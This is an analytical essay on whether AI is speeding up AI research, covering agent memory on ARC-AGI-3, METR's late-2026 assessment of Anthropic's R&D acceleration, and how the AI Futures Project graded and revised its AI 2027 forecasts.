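Agents usually retain what they learn by storing notes, and comparing the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses gives a rough measure of what notes lose. With the Standard harness, Astra depended on the notes it chose to keep. It wrote good notes, in its own dense shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but its best score was still 37 points lower than with the adapter, even though people can solve most of the games in a few minutes. The adapter also condenses old material, so summaries can work well when a developer has trained the model to use them. But a model writing notes has to guess what will matter later, and the Standard runs suggest that even Astra often guessed wrong.

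Notes work best when they are exact. In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for each game as it learned. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened. During the Fermat project, the agents shared a map of theorem statements that showed what to prove next, which Anthropic says was particularly helpful against "memory degradation". Later agents can rely completely on any theorem the checker has accepted.

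Few lessons learned in an office can be checked automatically. Suppose a client complains about one confusing chart, and the agent records that the client dislikes charts. No automatic check will catch the mistake, and it will make every later report worse. A new employee might make the same mistake, but would probably notice the client's puzzled look the next time.

A long context lets an agent keep everything without choosing what to save, but only until the window is full. An agent that produced 100,000 tokens a day would have 12.5 million after six months of working days. With a window of a million tokens, its harness would have to discard or condense at least 92% of them. OpenAI also says that a fuller window can slightly impair performance, and Lee and Choi's tests with screenshots suggest the same.

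Notes and long contexts have therefore replaced some learning on the job, mainly in programming and mathematics, where an agent can write a lesson down exactly and test it. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show that they can replace it over months, or in work where the lessons are vague. A fair trial would put an agent in a job for six months, then test it on new tasks with and without its notes. If the notes improved its work as much as six months' experience improves a new employee's, Karpathy's objection would no longer matter much in practice.

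Changing the weights would avoid these problems, and test-time training shows that this can work on a small scale. The 2025 contest winner on ARC-AGI-2 used it with a model of only four billion parameters. But that model only had to learn enough to solve one kind of puzzle, whereas an employee has to add skills for years without losing the old ones.

Developers can already collect records of a model's work and train the next model on them, which is a slower way to use experience. Niu and colleagues don't count this as learning during use, because the system that had the experience doesn't improve. This method may still be enough for skills that many users need, since one training run can include thousands of similar corrections. It helps much less with what a single employer wants, unless the developer trains a separate version for that employer.

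## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If current methods lack an ingredient such as continual learning, the delay to AGI depends on how fast researchers can find it. A workable method that would take twenty years to find at the pace of 2025 would take ten years at twice that pace and one year at twenty times that pace. So someone could be right about what language models lack and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

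The argument holds only if AI is speeding up AI research by a large amount, or by a small amount that keeps growing. Until this autumn, nearly all the evidence on the size of the speed-up came from the AI companies' own statements.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training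 compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, but Anthropic refused a few requests.

The main measurement uses the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI applies Epoch AI's method to a set of results that includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

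Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put the trend through Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year. If METR's earlier slope was similar, its later slope is about 26 points a year. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.6 came out four months after the date METR used to divide the two periods.

With so few models, it is hard to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, putting it about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, scored only one point above the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

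Unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. METR had scores for three that finished training between July and October. The estimate in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and including newer models raised it to 1.9. But outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and the estimate also depends on the method of analysis.

| METR's comparison or judgement | Pace relative to the earlier period |
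|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff on the project share it, though some disagree. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the judgement comes from wishful thinking.

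METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. To explain a steeper trend, Anthropic's training compute would have had to grow faster than before, and METR found that it hadn't. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because progress depends heavily on compute and good ideas get harder to find, so without faster growth in compute, some other input would have to increase a great deal.

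METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that share means AI raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution raised it to 1.24 times, and if it is 3 times as fast, to 2.6 times. These figures are relative to the earlier period, when Anthropic's staff already used AI, so they don't measure the speedup over research done without AI.

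### What Anthropic knew and what it redacted

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

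The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically unimportant, but readers of the public version could easily have assumed the number was much smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also said that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

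Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's study. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would release a report on how fast it is progressing.

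Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. Readers can see the AECI result, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity can mean a twofold gain in progress

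Employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the average reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

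People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses earlier surveys in which Anthropic researchers reported a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6 and an average fourfold gain from Mythos. He cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated their gains. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

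Another survey shows how the wording affects the answer. METR (2026) asked people about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gains may differ partly because people use the time they save on work they would previously have skipped. An engineer who can now build a chart in two minutes may build ten where she used to build one, and only the first may affect a decision. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

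Controlled trials can instead underestimate the benefit of AI. In one METR trial, developers submitted tasks, some of which they then had to do without AI. METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. When developers hold back such tasks, the trial misses large speedups, and the problem gets worse as developers come to depend on the tools.

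Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and finds that coding agents alone then make researchers more than twice as productive under every economic model he tried.

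The reasoning depends on how much other work the code requires. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and reading results. Suppose also that each new piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend all her time on the other work, so she would complete twice as much research with twice as much code. Eight times as much code therefore means either that the other work has also become much faster or that the company now writes more code for each piece of research. If it is mostly the latter, Kwa's assumption fails.

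Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" to make productivity claims precise. A fourfold acceleration means that Anthropic would value its AI assistance as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a fourfold acceleration from Mythos very unlikely.

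A real twelvefold gain in this sense would still not make progress twelve times as fast. Experiments also need chips, so suppose research output grows with the square root of labour when the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. Twelve times the labour then gives about 3.5 times the research. Suppose also that only half of progress used to come from research and the other half from growth in training compute, which continues at its old rate. The new pace is

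0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 ≈ 2.2.

Under these assumptions, METR's estimate would be about right even if the employees were exactly right. If all progress came from research and research needed only labour, the same survey answer would imply progress twelve times as fast. This is why METR can say the surveys are consistent with a doubling of the pace, even though they provide little evidence for one.

### Measures from the companies themselves

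Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so mistakes in how they judge Claude's contribution could affect the whole series.

Even if the 26% of the work that AI leads took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would finish only 1.35 times as much. If 90% of the work took no human time, it would finish ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times, as long as nothing else held it back. Most of the effect comes from automating the last few tasks, which will probably be the hardest to automate.

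Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through them reaches about 92% in February 2027. Either shape is reasonable, and both depend on the tasks people still lead being as easy to hand over as the ones Claude already leads.

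OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in AI self-improvement measures usefulness. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers almost the same question in a poll, and 27 preferred the company's latest model. That near-unanimous preference is hard to dismiss, even from a small group of employees, but it doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

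One way to reach "Critical", the next level in that framework, is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time an equivalent step took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well short of a fivefold acceleration, although the two companies use different measures and comparison periods.

### Could something other than AI explain the acceleration?

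Anthropic has been growing very quickly, and money pays for researchers, data and chips for experiments as well as larger training runs. If Anthropic tripled its research staff, and research output grew only with the square root of their number because people duplicate each other's work and compete for chips, it would still get 1.7 times as much research. But hiring can explain a steeper trend only if its staff grew faster than in the earlier period. METR, which had the headcount figures, attributed only about a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI, but outsiders can't repeat that calculation.

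Spending and AI also overlap as explanations, because Anthropic has to pay for the chips that agents run on. Some of the acceleration METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on a rapidly growing budget for agents. The acceleration would still be real, but it could fade if revenue growth slowed.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already proven, so its scores can rise faster than the industry's best. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, but Bot Mutiny reports two other readings from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the all-developer figure misleading. Even 1.4 would be an acceleration, but it would be much weaker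 evidence that AI research is about to take off.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But that slowness can't easily explain why including the newest models raised the estimate, because the comparison period stayed the same.

METR's warning about easily checked tasks is a more serious objection. Anthropic could be improving its models' mathematics and coding twice as fast while making ordinary progress on their research taste or ability to learn on the job. Much of AI research can also be graded, so improvement on such tasks could still speed up development of the next model. METR also found signs that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. But neither point shows that Anthropic is finding missing ingredients twice as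 fast, which is what would bring AGI closer if any are missing.

Epoch AI avoids relying on one company or one idea of how progress changes by fitting seven kinds of trend to several measures of ability. These include a straight line, lines that bend at a date estimated from the data, exponential growth, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. If the separate lines fit best, a new type of model may have caused a one-time jump rather than continuing acceleration. These tests can't show whether AI caused the change, and only the companies have records of who or what did the work.

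### When acceleration would sustain itself

If AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace could stay there or keep rising, depending on whether better AI adds to research faster than further progress gets harder.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given number of chips, and let E be research effort. A simple model is

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β.

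Here c is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of chips if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

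Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months and that twice the research effort does twice the work in the same time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the previous one, the next takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If it needs three times as much, the next takes 18 months. The last row of the table uses the 1.5 figure but adds a shortage of chips for experiments, so that doubling A multiplies research output by only 1.41.

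| Work needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |
| 1.5 times as much, with scarce chips for experiments | 12 months | 12.7 months | 13.5 months | 14.3 months |

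The top and bottom rows assume the same supply of ideas, so the limit on experiments alone turns an acceleration into a slight slowdown. A developer could still speed up by buying more chips each year, but the acceleration would then depend on those purchases.

We can't tell from METR's finding of a doubled pace which row applies, because people still do much of Anthropic's research. METR heard that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. While people remain necessary, doubling the software's efficiency doesn't double total research effort. The pace can also rise for a while because AI is taking over more tasks, even if λ is smaller than β and progress would slow once AI had taken over all of them.

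METR saw no sign that shortages of ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, because new information changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study. A shortage that doesn't prevent progress could still stop it from accelerating, as in the last row.

The evidence would be better if the AECI trend kept getting steeper through 2027 while Anthropic's compute, staff and spending on agents grew no faster than before. Even then, doubling times could not keep shrinking as they do in the top row, where infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Training runs take time however well they are designed, and so does testing whether an agent learns over months in a job.

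## How forecasters have graded themselves against new models

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised many forecasters, including the group best known for predicting such an acceleration. After a surprise like that, how much to trust a forecaster's new dates depends partly on how accurate the old ones were, but few AI forecasters keep records detailed enough to check.

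The AI Futures Project can check its record against *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario it published on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* gives figures along the way for revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and other measures. The team did not expect every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs adopt in the story. Counting right and wrong details would therefore be a poor test, and the project mostly grades the scenario's speed.

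### Measuring the pace of a scenario

The method in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) starts from today's real level on some measure and asks when the scenario reached the same level. The grade is

pace = time the scenario took ÷ time reality took,

with both times counted from publication. A grade of 100% means that reality is on schedule, and 50% means that it is taking twice as long.

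OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario predicted $500 billion in June 2025. The rise therefore took about six months instead of the predicted two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. Lifland gave the project's own grade as 44% in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. The method is too imprecise this early to distinguish between the two figures, because the dates are given only by month. Depending on the days chosen in June and October, the result ranges from 28% to 49%.

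The grades for 2025 varied widely.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| 80% time horizon for coding, against the model's central path | – | – | 104% |
| 80% time horizon for coding, against the published graph | – | – | 66% |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 44% |
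| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | well behind |
| Speed-up of AI software research | – | – | 17% |

Time horizons have two rows because the project's original graph contained an error. Progress was slow compared with the published line, but on schedule compared with the line a correct version of the model would have produced. The published line is fairer for judging the forecast as published, because anyone's record improves if they can fix mistakes after seeing the results. The corrected line is more useful for judging the reasoning behind the forecast.

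The project put the overall pace of progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's. It got this figure by averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project prefers the lower figure because seven of the predictions are about computing power, which it considers less informative about the pace of AI than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but weighting the predictions equally would make the scenario look noticeably more accurate.

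Forecasters can also use a pace to make a new forecast. In the scenario, full automation of coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. That year began 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project expected growth in training compute and staff to slow as well, so it moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

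This calculation assumes that a scenario that was somewhat too fast about 2025 will be too fast by the same factor about 2027. One reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, in which ordinary progress continues until early 2027 and then AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work. A good grade on the first story is weak evidence about the second. The newsletter argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier change make similar predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation. He was right that some evidence would come early, since METR's study bears directly on how much AI speeds up research.

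In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as the working figure. The rise from 65% to 75% may mean that progress had caught up somewhat, but the list of measures had also changed. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. Removing measures can change the average even if progress stays the same. If four measures have grades of 100%, 90%, 80% and 20%, their average is 72.5%, but it rises to 90% when the last one is removed. Here, removing the benchmark predictions raised the average and removing the compute predictions lowered it, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the removals explain.

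Parts of the scenario's account of mid-2026 had plainly not happened. China had not merged its AI companies' projects, and American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario gives OpenBrain. The largest quantitative error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. The survey the project had chosen showed no increase, but the project thought AI was obviously more prominent than a year before and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey.

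An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, rated the scenario's early months more favorably than the project did. It found that essentially everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described reality as one month behind. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, a pace of 83%. The review mostly checked whether predicted events had happened, while the project graded numerical predictions, on which the scenario did worse.

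### The 17% grade for research speed-up

The worst grade in the table is the project's 17% for AI's uplift to research on AI software, the measure that matters most to the argument. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up some kind of work, and the scenario's later events depend on this one. Second Thoughts took the 17% as a sign that the central part of the forecast was far behind, while easier measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average.

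Kokotajlo replied that the grade was low because the scenario had started from too high an estimate of uplift, the amount AI tools help researchers. By early 2026 the project had lowered its estimate for April 2025. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, developers took longer when they could use AI. Kokotajlo argued that uplift had risen about as steeply as the scenario predicted, but from a lower level.

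Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario's uplift begins at 1.20 and rises by 0.02 a month, while real uplift begins at 1.03 and rises at the same rate. After ten months, real uplift is 1.23. The scenario reached that level in 1.5 months, so the grade is 1.5 divided by 10, or 15%, even though both rose equally fast.

In that case, the grade gives a badly misleading forecast. At 15% of the predicted pace, something that happens 24 months into the scenario would take more than 13 years. But if the predicted and actual lines are parallel, reality would reach that level only eight and a half months late. Kokotajlo's defence is therefore sound if the slope really was as predicted. This is hard to check, because nobody observes uplift directly and the grade compares two of the project's own estimates.

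Lifland described the same figure differently, saying that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a grade of 83%. The project's report fits the lower grade better. It estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was close to its level at the start of the scenario, so by this method very little of the predicted progress had happened.

Lifland graded valuations at 44%, but a few months later he said they were about on trend. The scenario has $1 trillion for April 2026, and trading on secondary markets valued OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above that. A reader pointed out that OpenAI's last official valuation was $852 billion. Private companies get a new official valuation only when they raise money, so a grade based on official valuations can stay low for months and then jump.

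Kokotajlo also noted that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario, and argued that revenue is closely related to what AI can do in the real world. Second Thoughts described the figures as extraordinary for such a young technology, but low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal tasks raises a similar doubt about the time-horizon grade, because that grade compares the scenario with METR's tasks and doesn't account for any gap between those tasks and real research.

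### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

*AI 2027* is a scenario describing one possible future, and the project's members publish their actual forecasts separately. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to it in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily differ from the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, and still think AGI will more likely than not come after 2029.

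| Date of forecast | Central dates |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift by Lifland |
| August 2026 | Automated coder slightly earlier; even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all members of the team who signed the update) |

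The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates with a new model at the end of 2025. A reader commenting on the project's blog attributed the change to more conservative estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do the work alone. Kokotajlo replied that his own median for an automated coder had moved from 2027 to 2029. So the project had lowered its estimate of this early speedup, and less than a year later METR found the speedup to be surprisingly high.

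In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecast dates earlier. It lists several reasons, including newly tested models and a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons, down from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching three years instead of one takes about 1.6 more doublings, or roughly six months at a doubling time of four months. A good part of the shift in his median therefore came from his new opinion about what time horizon an automated coder would need.

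The August update added a method that avoids this problem. It extrapolates coding uplift, the speed-up AI gives to software engineers, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, doubles in this sense every D months, and has to reach 20 for an automated coder, the wait is

D × log₂(19 ÷ (U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months and a date around May 2028. But the result depends heavily on the uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and the project derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from their surveys. Those figures give a wait of nine months. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, moves the date to 2030 if the doubling time stays at his estimate of five months.

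He was struck that three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue, gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is less reassuring because he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts didn't make clear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. The new assumption can only make the dates earlier, so it may account for part of any change since then.

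### The update of 10 November

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In METR's main measurement, progress was 1.9 times as fast, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

They then used their model to reproduce the path of *AI 2027* and found that it reaches the same figure around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account of the update. Reality was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario. By the project's usual method, 24 months of the scenario took 19 months of real time, a pace of 126%. In early 2026, the grade for a closely related measure had been 17%. If METR is right, there must have been some acceleration in between, but a change this large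 also shows how much the grade for uplift depends on whose estimate is used.

To turn the new figure into dates for a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods.

| Method | What it assumes | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Models keep improving at the recent, faster rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The gains that Anthropic's staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
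| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation keeps following its trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point on the index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI software improves itself faster and faster | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The project's full model, made to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

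The research-taste method extends the recent rise in ability in a straight line until a model's judgement about experiments matches that of the best researchers. It doesn't allow for further acceleration, so it is conservative if AI's help keeps growing. The later of its two dates comes from one way of handling the uncertainty in its inputs.

The method based on ECI points tracks how much each gain in general ability speeds up research. If, for example, one extra point used to make software research 1% faster and now makes it 3% faster, the method assumes that this percentage will keep rising in a straight line. It gives December if the staff surveys are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago. In the second case the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper.

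Labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may be too cautious, but they also think employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Tom Davidson's toy model applies only if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. In that case, it predicts superintelligence within about a year.

Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but they aren't independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and a mistake in how METR or Anthropic's staff judge AI's contribution would affect more than one date. The automation levels and staff surveys also cover only one company.

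The last method, which gives the earliest date, filters simulations from the AI Futures Model. The model has many uncertain settings, such as how quickly research taste improves, so the software runs many simulations of the following years, each with randomly drawn values for those settings. The filter keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and half of those reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The dates become later when the filter also requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in a typical simulation that passes the first filter.

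The surviving simulations imply that, in the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. TasteVal supports this for problems with a clear score, on which Claude Opus 5.5 used less experimental computation than experts did. METR's finding that none of the evaluations AI designed were useful is evidence against it. If AI's taste is worse than the simulations assume, something else must be producing the acceleration, and February 2027 is probably too early.

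### Why a result with a chance under 4% came about

Less than three months before the November update, the model's probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive on the team. Such a result can mean that something unlikely happened, that the model was wrong, or that the new estimate is too high.

Lifland and colleagues mostly pursue the second explanation. They looked at the model's settings and structure, called the analysis highly preliminary, and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that AI's coding ability was already close to that of an automated coder. In August, Brendan Halstead had named other reasons the model might be too slow. It didn't fully account for a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains that might produce unusually fast progress in 2026, and its chip investment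 data was from the previous December.

The third explanation deserves more weight than the filter gives it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that the true speed-up is 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is 1.2, and that a study like METR's would report 1.7 60% of the time if the true figure is 1.7 and 10% of the time if it is 1.2. Out of 1,000 such cases, 24 would produce a correct report of 1.7 and 96 would produce a mistaken one, so the forecaster should give the report only a 20% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, and someone with good reason to distrust the old model would start with more than 4%. But filtering the simulations for a match with 1.7 treats METR's guess as nearly certain, when METR would not be surprised by a total pace as low as 1.3.

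Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence behind METR's guess. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of an intelligence explosion complains that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

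Mowshowitz objects that forecasters should not have needed METR's report. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was accelerating their work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a careful AI forecaster, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In Mowshowitz's view, forecasters erred by discounting what the companies said. Discounting such claims is reasonable in principle, since developers benefit from them, but forecasters seem to have discounted them too heavily in this case.

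He also thinks many people then overreacted. Lifland wrote that his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. In the August update, he had said he was glad he set his 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because the model might contain mistakes. He made a similar but smaller adjustment in August. By November, the unknown mistake appeared to have made the model's dates too late rather than too early.

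Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, defends a large revision. He treats the report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he thought, because AI already helps more than he expected and is also improving faster. He treats it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, though people tend to treat the two conclusions as one.

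### Other forecasting records

In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) graded his own expectations against GPT-5 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, under which the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings less. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jump.

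He had been too optimistic about a benchmark, but within about a year he was too pessimistic about a similar kind of work. He had expected models to manage software tasks about four times as long as they could on METR's suite when the results were cheap and easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the true factor at around 20 and thinks more than 100 is plausible. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimates horizons two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

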